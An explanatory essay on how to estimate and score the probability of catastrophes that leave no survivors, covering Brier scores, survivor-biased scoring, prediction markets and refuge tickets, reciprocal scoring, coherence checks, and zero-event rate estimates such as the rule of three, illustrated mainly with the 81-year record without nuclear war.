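# Learning calibrated beliefs about risks that give no survivable feedback

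## What makes some risks impossible to learn from by experience?

People learn how dangerous most things are by watching what happens. Insurers count house fires and hospitals count deaths after surgery, and they raise their estimates when the counts are higher than expected. A few hazards do not allow this. If an asteroid, an all-out nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an advanced AI system outside human control killed everyone, nobody would be left to notice that the estimate had been too low. Governments and laboratories still have to act on some estimate of these risks, so it matters what they base it on.

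### How a weather forecaster learns

Each day, a forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, then checks the rain gauge to see whether it rained. She learns little from a single day, since rain after a 30% forecast doesn't make the forecast wrong. Over several hundred days, she can compare her probabilities with how often it rained. Her forecasts are *calibrated* if it rained on about 30% of the days to which she gave 30%, and on about 80% of the days to which she gave 80%. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, call a person who says 80% and is right only 70% of the time overconfident.

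Their review of the research found that weather forecasters were well calibrated but most other people were not. In rain forecasts that the US Weather Bureau collected nationwide in 1967 and 1968, the stated probabilities for the nearest forecast period differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points. When experimenters asked other people for a range wide enough to hold the true value of some quantity 98% of the time, the true value fell outside it 20 to 50% of the time.

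The forecasters' skill probably comes from years of daily practice with quick results, though the review treats this as a reasonable guess. It also describes an experiment that is consistent with this explanation. Fourteen people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and stated how confident they were. After each of five sessions they saw how well their confidence had matched their accuracy, and by the last session the mismatch had fallen by 48% on average. Six others did the same task but saw only a tally of their answers, without being told which were right, and their mismatch grew by 36%. Both groups were tiny.

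Comparing forecasters takes a grade, and a very common one comes from a meteorologist at the Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between the forecast and what happened. In the modern form, *f* is the stated probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the *Brier score* is the average over all *n* forecasts:

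Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (f − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added together the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his numbers are twice as large.) Brier worked through ten actual forecasts, and it had rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's scale, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The constant 30% forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella, so a good score takes more than calibration.

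Brier was also worried about forecasters who play the system, saying whatever will get a good grade instead of what they think. Squaring the error removes the temptation. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* but states *q*. Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what she states. The term before it has its minimum, zero, when *q* equals *p*, so she does best by stating her true belief. A scoring rule with this property is *proper*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls it strictly proper if no other answer does equally well.

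Some scoring rules look reasonable but reward people for reporting something other than what they believe. Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that absolute error rewards extreme forecasts: someone who believes 30% can lower their expected error from 0.42 to 0.30 by saying 0% instead. To avoid this, forecasting websites use proper scoring rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Good Judgment Open grades its users with the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score.

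### Bayes's rule and the likelihood ratio

A score has to wait for the outcome. Before then a forecaster has only evidence, and Bayes's rule gives the amount by which evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose an office worker in a room without windows has heard a forecast of a 20% chance of rain, which is odds of 1 to 4. A colleague who brings an umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 10% of dry days walks in with one. The umbrella is eight times as probable if it is raining, so the worker multiplies 1/4 by 8 to get odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%. If the colleague had come in without an umbrella, the ratio would have been 20/90, and the probability of rain would have dropped to about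 5%. If the colleague carries an umbrella every day, the ratio is 1, and seeing it should not change the worker's estimate.

The 80% and the 10% come from months of seeing the same colleague on wet days and dry ones. Without the wet days, the 80% would be a guess, and so would the likelihood ratio. We have no observations of human extinction, so the corresponding estimates for it are guesses too.

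### What a terminal catastrophe removes

A *terminal catastrophe* is an event that leaves nobody to record it, score a forecast of it or correct the mistake. In the Brier formula, *o* would be 1 for such an event, but nobody would be left to calculate the score. Every score that anyone does calculate will therefore use *o* = 0, so lower forecasts will get better scores whether or not they were sensible.

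A fatal outcome also removes the person who would have learned from it. Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree about expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it deserves trust only where the environment is predictable and the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. Feeling sure of a judgment does not show that it is accurate. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he was convinced that he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were close to worthless, but he still felt convinced. A specialist in human extinction can build up the same conviction over a whole career without ever receiving such statistics.

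A forecaster who rightly gave a terminal catastrophe a high probability also gets no credit for it. Those who pay to prevent one get little credit either, because successful prevention and needless prevention look alike afterwards. Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, compares such spending to insurance whose payoff may never be visible. Leigh contrasts this with pandemics. SARS, Ebola and Zika each served as a warning, and people then learned from COVID, in a terrible way, how little protective equipment and testing capacity many rich countries had.

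### Who is left to learn

Whether people can learn from a disaster depends on who survives it. A pilot who dies in a crash learns nothing from it, but investigators read the flight recorder and airlines change their procedures. Reactor operators can also learn from accidents at other plants. Sagan (1986) notes in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War* that in 1985 Soviet experts put the chance of a meltdown at Chernobyl at 0.0001 a year. When the reactor melted down the following spring, operators elsewhere could compare that estimate with the outcome.

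Human extinction would leave no one to learn from it, whereas even the loss of a whole town leaves people elsewhere who can. In 1902 the civil authorities on Martinique reassured everyone about the rumblings of Mount Pelée and opposed any precautions. The eruption killed some 26,000 people in the port of St Pierre, nearly everyone there, but the rest of the world could still learn from it about volcanoes and officials.

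The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* uses a similar scheme, sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by whether those affected can recover ("endurable") or cannot ("terminal"). Bostrom calls risks that are both global and terminal existential. "Terminal" covers more than extinction, since it includes outcomes such as permanent enslavement that cripple people's prospects but leave them alive. Extinction would leave no one to record the event or score the forecasts, while survivors of these other outcomes could still do both, though they could not undo what happened.

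Nuclear war does not fit neatly into such a scheme, because nobody knows whether it would leave survivors. Sagan reports that the biologists who studied its aftermath in 1983 could not exclude human extinction but did not say it was certain. He also cites an international study which estimated that the planet could support about 50 million people if they had to live off natural ecosystems as hunter-gatherers did. Most people would die in that case, but the species would survive. All-out nuclear war is therefore a *potentially terminal event*, meaning one that could become a terminal catastrophe but would not certainly do so. Its risk depends on the chance that the war happens and the chance that nobody survives it. Knowledge of false alarms helps estimate only the first, and crop science is more relevant to the second.

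The first atomic bomb test posed this kind of risk too. Bostrom notes that some people at the time were concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but he still counts it as a real risk because the people deciding whether to run the test could not be sure. People could learn from the test only because the atmosphere did not ignite, since nobody would have survived if it had.

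Hazards also differ in how much history they have. Asteroids hit the Earth and supervolcanoes erupted long before there were people, and researchers have used the traces to estimate how often these events occur. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) give the example of a one in ten million annual chance of an extinction-level impact. They add that no such frequency exists for human extinction, since it has never happened, so getting from a large eruption to the end of humanity still requires judgement. The geological record is also open to interpretation, and researchers dispute whether survivors can expect to find a complete record.

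New technologies provide even less evidence to learn from. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood…*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on existential hazards. In 45% of them, including every source on AI, the estimates rested at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to data or a model.

### Early statements of the problem

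The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg described a milder version of this problem in his 1972 paper *Science and Trans-Science*. He coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Testing this directly, at the usual level of confidence, would take about eight billion mice. Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers had calculated at something like one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg wrote that checking this figure would require building perhaps 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Only one accident would be expected in those ten million reactor-years, and one accident would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

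A letter in *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had confused questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The objection is fair, and terminal catastrophe makes the confusion worse. Weinberg's reactor question is answerable in principle, because with enough money and patience someone would eventually observe the result. In some cases an experiment on human extinction would be easy enough to run, but no one would be left to observe the result.

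The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) that the long-term effects of nuclear war are not open to experimental verification, "at least not more than once". Rowe and Beard trace the better-known wording, about theories that involve the end of the world, through a later article in *The New Yorker* to a television appearance in October 1983.

Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity's habits for handling danger developed in response to risks such as poisonous food, car accidents and epidemics, where people could try something, get hurt and adjust. With existential risks, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the threat and pay for prevention in advance. This is true of errors that cause an existential catastrophe, but most mistakes with dangerous technology are far less harmful, and people survive to study them.

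### The evidence that remains

Quite a lot of evidence about these risks is still available, all of it indirect. It includes how long the catastrophe has gone without happening and the fact that people are still here to ask about it. Near misses are also evidence. Astronomers can use asteroids that pass close to the Earth to help estimate how often one will hit. Engineers can break a disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each from parts that fail often enough to count, and multiply those chances. In some cases, physics can substitute for experience. Today in Science History reproduces a 1990 passage in which Sagan and the atmospheric chemist Richard Turco explain that they inferred nuclear winter, the cold and dark after a large nuclear war, from the governing physics.

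Beard and colleagues note that nobody can calibrate experts on unprecedented events, but that one can test the same experts on nearer and more common events, such as short-term milestones in AI, and hope that the skill carries over. Using proxy indicators, which are observable things that stand in for the outcome, depends on a similar hope.

All of this affects a belief through the likelihood ratio, which for these hazards is mostly either close to 1 or guesswork. Beard and colleagues conclude that the starting estimate therefore matters far more than in ordinary science, where evidence soon corrects a poor one. As an example of how large the resulting disagreements can be, they describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a global pandemic. Both used the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, but the results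 differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. If weather forecasters disagreed that much about tomorrow's rain, they could tell within a week whose forecasts were unreliable.

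## Can anyone be scored on a catastrophe that would end the scoring?

Suppose the true chance of a terminal catastrophe is 2% a year. Every January two forecasters give a probability for the year ahead. One always says 2% and the other always says 0%. Their Brier scores, in which lower is better, would be:

| | Says 2% | Says 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Score in a year without the catastrophe | 0.0004 | 0 |
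| Score in the year of the catastrophe | 0.9604 | 1 |
| Expected score per year, if someone records both kinds of year | 0.0196 | 0.0200 |

The 2% forecaster is right, and in expectation she has the better score. Her advantage comes entirely from the year of the catastrophe, when she beats her rival by 0.0396, enough to make up for 99 quiet years. But nobody will be alive to record that year's score. The chance that the world lasts fifty years is about 36% (0.98 to the fiftieth power), and in every world that does, the 0% forecaster has a perfect record and the 2% forecaster a slightly worse one.

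Survivors would rank the two forecasters the same way whether the true annual chance were zero or 10%. At 10%, only about one world in 200 would last fifty years, and the people in it would still rank the 0% forecaster higher. A different scoring rule wouldn't help. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% to something that then happens, but nobody would survive this catastrophe to apply the penalty.

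### Why a proper rule stops being proper

If a catastrophe has a true chance *p* and a forecaster states a probability *q*, her expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Survivors only record the second term, which covers the years without a catastrophe. That term is smallest when *q* is zero, whatever *p* is, so a forecaster who wants a good score from survivors does best by saying 0%, even if she believes the chance is 2% or 20%.

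*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general result, though it addresses a different problem. When a grader gives some outcomes more weight than others, the forecast with the best expected score is the true probabilities multiplied by those weights and rescaled to add up to 1. Survivors give survival a weight of 1 and catastrophe a weight of 0. If the true chance of catastrophe is 2%, the weighted values are 0.98 × 1 for survival and 0.02 × 0 for catastrophe, so the best-scoring forecast is 100% survival and 0% catastrophe.

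Lerch and colleagues worried about the opposite mistake of judging forecasters only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public about the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court later acquitted the scientists. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, a forecast that the researchers had deliberately set far too high had an average squared error of 6.96, against 0.67 for the best possible forecast. But on the highest 5% of observations, the bad forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Scoring forecasters only on disasters therefore rewards them for exaggerating the risk, and they are rewarded for denying it when only quiet years can be scored.

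They recommend weighted scores that stay proper, but these don't solve the survivors' problem. The censored likelihood score also grades the total probability a forecaster gave to outcomes outside the region of interest, so someone must survive to apply it when the outcome falls outside that region. The conditional likelihood score needs only the outcomes inside the region, and grades how the forecaster divided her probability among them. If survival is the only outcome in the region, everyone who gave it any chance at all gets the same score, so the score no longer rewards denying the risk but can't tell forecasters apart either.

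### Bets that nobody can collect

Prediction markets have the same problem. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and observers read a price of 30 cents as a probability of about 30%. Someone who buys a contract on human extinction loses her money if humanity survives and can't collect if it doesn't, so she should pay nothing for it, even if she thinks extinction is nearly certain.

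Prices for other events can be distorted too. Take a contract on whether two nuclear powers will sign a treaty, and suppose the chance is 50%. With the treaty there is no risk of extinction before the contract pays out, and without it the risk is 20%. Out of 100 possible worlds, 50 have a treaty, 40 have no treaty but survive, and 10 have nobody in them. A trader who cares only about worlds in which she can spend her winnings will count 50 treaties in 90 worlds, and pay up to 56 cents for a contract on an event with a 50% chance. In general she will pay

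price = P(event) × (1 − P(extinction if the event happens)) / (1 − P(extinction))

where extinction means extinction before the contract pays out. Events that make extinction less likely will look more probable than they are, and events that make it more likely will look less probable. If the event is extinction itself, the price is zero.

This is a toy model, and for most real contracts the effect would be tiny. If the overall risk before payout were 1% and the treaty removed all of it, the price would rise from 50 cents to 50.5 cents. The model also leaves out the enjoyment the trader could have had from spending her stake before the catastrophe.

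The economist Robin Hanson discusses ordinary financial markets in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*. Two other economists, Pindyck and Wang, had used postwar US data to estimate how large a disaster investors seemed to expect. Hanson extended their formula and estimated a 1.6 in 100,000 chance that a shock would destroy more than half of all capital in the next two centuries. He accepted that investors would not price in extinction, since it would destroy them and their assets, but he asked how likely extinction could be if there was almost no chance of losing even 95% of capital. The question is reasonable for disasters that come in all sizes, but as Hanson added, a curve fitted to price changes would miss very large disasters that follow a different pattern from small ones.

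The optimist can get around the problem of collecting by paying first. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if this hasn't happened by the start of 2030. That is a real return of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from a loan. Yudkowsky replied there that the bet was not necessarily a strong statement of belief. He said he had asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival because Caplan kept winning bets and he himself kept losing them.

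*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that a second pessimist, Greg Colburn, accepted $250 in 2026 in exchange for paying $500 in 2030. The implied interest rate is about 19% a year or more above inflation, which is harder to explain as ordinary borrowing, though the sum is small enough that he may just have wanted to make a public point. Because the optimist pays first, the pessimist can enjoy the money before the predicted catastrophe. But the only result anyone will ever announce is a win for the optimist, since no one would be left to announce the alternative.

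### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson's own solution, in *Refuge Markets*, was to trade something that keeps its value until very near the catastrophe. He imagined a refuge in a mine, with years of food and power, that opens every six months for supplies and new residents. A ticket would entitle its holder to a place there for a particular period. The more likely a disaster seemed in that period, the more people would pay in advance for the ticket.

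Ticket prices would also depend on interest rates, people's wealth and the local economy. To remove these effects, Hanson's *Compare Refuge, Resort* proposes pairing each refuge with an equally basic resort that offers little protection, such as a cheap hotel above the refuge. The number of resort tickets people would swap for one refuge ticket would then indicate the risk. Organisers could also sell tickets valid only if a government started some programme, such as geoengineering, and others valid only if it didn't. If a refuge ticket cost three resort tickets with the programme and two without it, traders would apparently think the programme made disaster more likely.

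As Joshua Fox points out in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, refuge tickets work only for disasters in which shelters help, people have time to reach them, and someone still honours the tickets. Hanson had already argued that a substantial chance of the tickets being honoured would be enough. The requirement that shelters help is a more serious limit. A terminal catastrophe would kill the people in the refuge as well as those in the resort, so a refuge ticket would be worth no more than a resort ticket, however likely the catastrophe was. Refuge tickets could therefore help us estimate the risk of potentially terminal events, such as nuclear war, but only of the versions that a refuge can withstand.

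The researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* (futarchy is Hanson's proposal to choose policies with betting markets). He accepted that refuge tickets might let winners collect. But someone who badly overestimates the risk will gradually lose all their money, while someone who underestimates it loses nothing until the catastrophe comes, and perhaps not even then. Until then, the market would eliminate pessimists but not optimists, and survivors' Brier scores favor optimists in the same way. Armstrong suggested betting on near misses instead, because they happen repeatedly and people survive them.

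A ticket holder can profit before any catastrophe by selling to someone who has become more frightened, which somewhat weakens the objection. But she would then be betting on what other people will come to believe, and they may be wrong.

### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal scoring* pays people for predicting beliefs on purpose, but is choosy about whose beliefs they predict. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recommend this procedure:

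1. Recruit forecasters with good track records.
2. Divide them into two groups that cannot talk to each other.
3. Ask everyone the question and find the median answer in each group.
4. Pay each forecaster according to how close their answer was to the other group's median.

Nobody has to wait for the outcome, so the question can be about the year 2100 or about something no one will ever observe. The hope is that a forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and well informed will do best by working out the answer herself.

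Other strategies can also win. Karger and colleagues imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Once all three give the same answer, whichever it is, nobody can gain by changing theirs. The game therefore has three equilibria, two of which require little or no work from the players.

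To rule out the lazy ones, the researchers assume that Anna always does the work, and that Bob and Charlie know that someone in the game does. They also assume that everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to say 500 million to match her. These assumptions make them do the work, but 500 million is only the answer these three people reach through serious modelling, and nothing in the game makes it correct.

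A forecaster who knows something that the other group doesn't also has a reason to leave it out. The researchers propose using large groups to address this. If each of 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This should work for facts that anyone could look up, but it helps less when a forecaster has an unpopular argument that the other group would read and reject.

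### Two tests of the method

In the first study, in June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online (after exclusions) forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of 17 *superforecasters*, people with a documented record of accurate short-range forecasts. In the third group, prizes went to people drawn at random.

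The group predicting the superforecasters did about as well as the group predicting reality. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, their median scores were −0.52 and −0.53, against −0.34 for the people with no reason to be accurate. The group predicting reality did slightly better on a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates. So the method can reward effort about as well as an ordinary score does. But the superforecasters were the most accurate people in the study, with a median of −0.87, so anyone trying to predict their answers was also trying to predict something close to the truth. Nobody knows whether such a panel would be close to the truth on human extinction.

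The second study used the full method, with two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID that year and the next, and how much 13 policies or bundles of policies would change those totals if the government introduced them immediately. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies for 2020 in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Both ranked a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order near the top, and their pooled forecast was that it would save over 40,000 lives in 2020. Nobody can check that figure, because the government never introduced the bundle.

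The forecasts of the death toll without any new policy could be checked. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 deaths by the end of September. The 2020 error was not outrageous, since the forecasters had given roughly a one in four chance to a toll at least that high. But nobody could have told from the close agreement on policies that the typical forecast of deaths was much too low.

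The researchers' own mathematical model explains why. In it, each forecaster's estimate is the truth plus an independent random error, and more work makes the error smaller. Because the errors average out to zero, her estimate is also her best guess of what the others will say, so she reports it. Now add an error *b* that everyone shares:

her forecast = truth + *b* + her own error

the other group's median ≈ truth + *b*

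A forecaster's payment depends on the gap between her answer and the other panel's, so a bias *b* that all the forecasters share cancels out. They would work just as hard and earn just as much, but all of them would be wrong by *b*. Two panels of the Soviet experts who thought a meltdown at Chernobyl very unlikely could easily have predicted each other's answers and been paid for doing so.

The incentive to be honest isn't perfect either. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey after the COVID study, seven admitted sometimes reporting something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

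Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed using the method for threats to humanity, and the organisers of a large tournament on existential risks adopted it later that year. The method is attractive because a team can find out within days how well it predicted another team's forecast for 25 years ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions", and want to combine the method with ordinary scores on short-range questions. Those scores would reveal a shared error only if it also affected the short-range questions.

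### Checking for contradictions

Some errors can be found without any outcome or second group, because probabilities for related questions have to be consistent. Suppose a third forecaster gives a 2% chance of catastrophe in each year that the world reaches, but only 20% for the next fifty years. These answers contradict each other, because a 2% annual risk adds up to about 64% over fifty years. An overall risk of 20% would need a constant annual risk of about 0.45%. She can't tell from the arithmetic alone which of her numbers to change.

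In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) studies how much such *coherence* checks can prove about the calibration of AI models that answer many small questions separately, often where nobody has the correct answers. Suppose a model's average probability is 80% for "is it A?" and also 80% for "is it not A?". The true frequencies must add up to 100%, but the model's averages add up to 160%, so its two errors must total at least 60 percentage points, or average at least 30. Either answer could still be accurate. If A is true 80% of the time, for example, the whole error is in the answer to "is it not A?".

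These proofs depend on averages over many cases. Kato's example can be put in terms of rain. A forecaster who always knows whether it will rain gives the chance of rain as 0% or 100%, but when asked whether it will stay dry, she always says 50%. If it rains on half the days, each set of answers is perfectly calibrated, although the two never add up to 100% on any day. Human extinction has no long run of cases to average over. A contradiction between extinction forecasts shows that they can't all be right, but it doesn't measure how far they are from the truth.

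Kato also had four models sort two sets of texts into categories. One of the eight combinations failed a pilot test, so he did not collect the main data for it. For the other seven, he used coherence checks to show, without the correct categories, that the model was miscalibrated. The minimum error he could show ranged from 0.029 to 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correct categories were available, and the errors he estimated from them were larger every time. The coherence checks had found between about half and nine-tenths of the estimated error.

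A result of zero, however, means only that the check has not refuted the model's answers. A model whose answers are consistent with each other will pass every coherence check, even if the answers have nothing to do with the facts. For example, a forecaster who says 0% a year and 0% over fifty years is coherent, and so is one who says 2% a year and 64% over fifty years.

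## How much does a long record without catastrophe show?

A *clean record*, meaning a period in which the catastrophe has not happened, is logically consistent with both a forecast of 0% a year and one of 2%, but it is some evidence for 0%. By August 2026 the world had gone 81 years without a nuclear war, counting from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A clean record of that length would have a probability of about 19% if the true chance were 2% a year, and 100% if it were zero. The likelihood ratio is therefore about five to one in favour of 0%, which is far from conclusive. This calculation also assumes that survivors can treat a clean record as ordinary evidence, which philosophers dispute.

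### Three estimates from no events

Dividing the number of wars by the number of years gives 0/81, or zero, which is plainly too confident. Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without a death. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that they use the *rule of three*. If the chance of the event is *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule finds the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

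(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when *p* is small. If the rate were higher than 3/n, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing the event by now. In the keyhole surgery reports that Eypasch checked, no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on how many patients each report covered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. For 81 years without nuclear war, the upper bound is 3/81, or about 3.7% a year.

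*Laplace's rule* gives a best estimate instead of an upper bound. It starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable, then weights each rate by the probability it gave to the clean record. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, the average is

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary years to the 81-year record, one with a nuclear war and one without. This gives an estimate of 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. The Jeffreys estimate starts from a prior with more weight near 0 and near 100%, which amounts to adding half a year of each kind. It gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6% a year.

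| | Chance per year | Chance per century, if that rate is exactly right | Chance per century, allowing for doubt about the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3.7% | 98% | – |
| Laplace | 1.2% | 70% | 55% |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 46% | 33% |

The last two columns differ because nobody knows the rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year, so that it averages 1%. A steady 1% would give a 63% chance of war within a century. But there is an even chance of no danger at all, and otherwise an 87% chance of war, which makes about 43% overall. The last column uses a formula from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. After a clean record of length *t₀*, and with next to no prior information,

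P(no event in the next *t* years) = (t₀ / (t₀ + t))ᵃ

where *a* is 1 for a prior like Laplace's and ½ for one like Jeffreys's. When *a* is 1, any clean record has an even chance of lasting as long again. After 81 years without a nuclear war, the chance of another 81 would be 50%.

### How much comes from the prior

The Laplace and Jeffreys estimates use the same record, and both are supposed to start from ignorance, yet one is twice the other. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the estimate shrinks towards zero as the imaginary additions to the record shrink from one year with a catastrophe and one without towards none. They also point out that these supposedly neutral priors put half their weight on rates above 50%. Few people in 1945 can have considered a 50% annual chance of nuclear war a neutral starting estimate.

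A prior can instead reflect what someone believes. If it carries as much weight as having seen *a* events in *m* years, the estimate after *n* years without an event is a/(m + n). Suppose one official in 1945 expects nuclear war in one year out of 10 and another expects it in one year out of 1,000, each as firmly as if they had seen one war in that many years. After 81 years without nuclear war, the first official's estimate has fallen from 10% to 1/91, or 1.1%. The second's has barely changed, from 0.1% to 1/1,081, or 0.09%. The two estimates still differ by a factor of 12.

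Using the upper bound to avoid the argument about priors is not always cautious, as a case described by Winkler and colleagues shows. A newborn named Casey tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. The rule of three put the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that upper bound as the actual rate made a false positive seem more likely, so Casey's chance of having the disorder came out at only 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using a prior based on medical experts' knowledge of the test. A government could make the same mistake if it used 3.7% a year as a cautious figure for the risk of nuclear war under deterrence and compared it with the risk of an untried alternative, because overstating the risk under deterrence would make the alternative look safer by comparison.

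### What 81 clean years make improbable

The table below shows how probable the record would have been at different constant rates.

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 clean years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The record is over 2,000 times as probable with an annual risk of 1% as with one of 10%. Anyone who believed in 1945 that the risk was a steady 10% a year, but gave lower rates even a modest chance, should have abandoned that estimate long ago. A steady 5% is hard to defend too. But the record is only 1.08 times as probable at 0.01% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish those two rates. Lowering the rule of three's upper bound to 0.1% a year would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

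### A steady rate, separate years and the same hazard

These calculations assume that the chance of war was the same every year. If it varied, the record limits only the total risk over the period. A 30% chance of war in one year and no chance in the other 80 would leave a 70% chance of 81 years without war, so the record doesn't rule out one very dangerous year. False alarms and crises may help identify the dangerous years, which a count of wars can't distinguish from the rest. The limit on past risk applies to the future only if conditions stay much the same.

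The formulas also treat each year as a separate test. Long calm periods might instead alternate with long dangerous ones, perhaps because an arrangement between the great powers holds for generations and then breaks down. A clean record would then be good evidence that the past 81 years were calm, but very weak evidence about what happens afterward. Software engineers have studied a simpler form of this problem, in which one failure makes the next more likely. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which small departures from independence made a significant difference. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even the slightest correlation could, in the worst case, lead to dangerously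 optimistic claims.

The hazard must also stay similar in kind throughout the record. In August 1945 only one country had atomic bombs, and nobody had hydrogen bombs or intercontinental missiles. The starting date is also a choice, since the count begins just after atomic bombs destroyed two cities. Including 1945 as a year of nuclear war gives one event in 82 years. Laplace's rule then becomes 2/(n + 2), and the estimate doubles to 2.4%. There is a reasonable case for leaving 1945 out, because Japan could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the same reasoning casts doubt on including the late 1940s.

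A long clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for a new or growing technology. Its risk may depend on how much people use it, in which case a count of years is misleading. Suppose use doubles every year and each use carries the same unknown risk. Next year's use will then slightly exceed all past use combined. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, with use in place of time, gives the chance of a first disaster next year as about 50% if *a* = 1 and about 29% if *a* = ½. These figures are the same after ten clean years as after thirty. If the technology also becomes more powerful as it spreads, the assumption of a constant risk per use is too optimistic.

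Evidence from old conditions can still raise confidence in a system's safety after conditions change. In a worked example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor starts out 80% confident that a self-driving vehicle is reliable enough. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new driving conditions, the assessor can be 84% confident. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises this to about 90%, where it levels off.

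### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced the same limits with software whose failure could crash an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliners called for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at exactly this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

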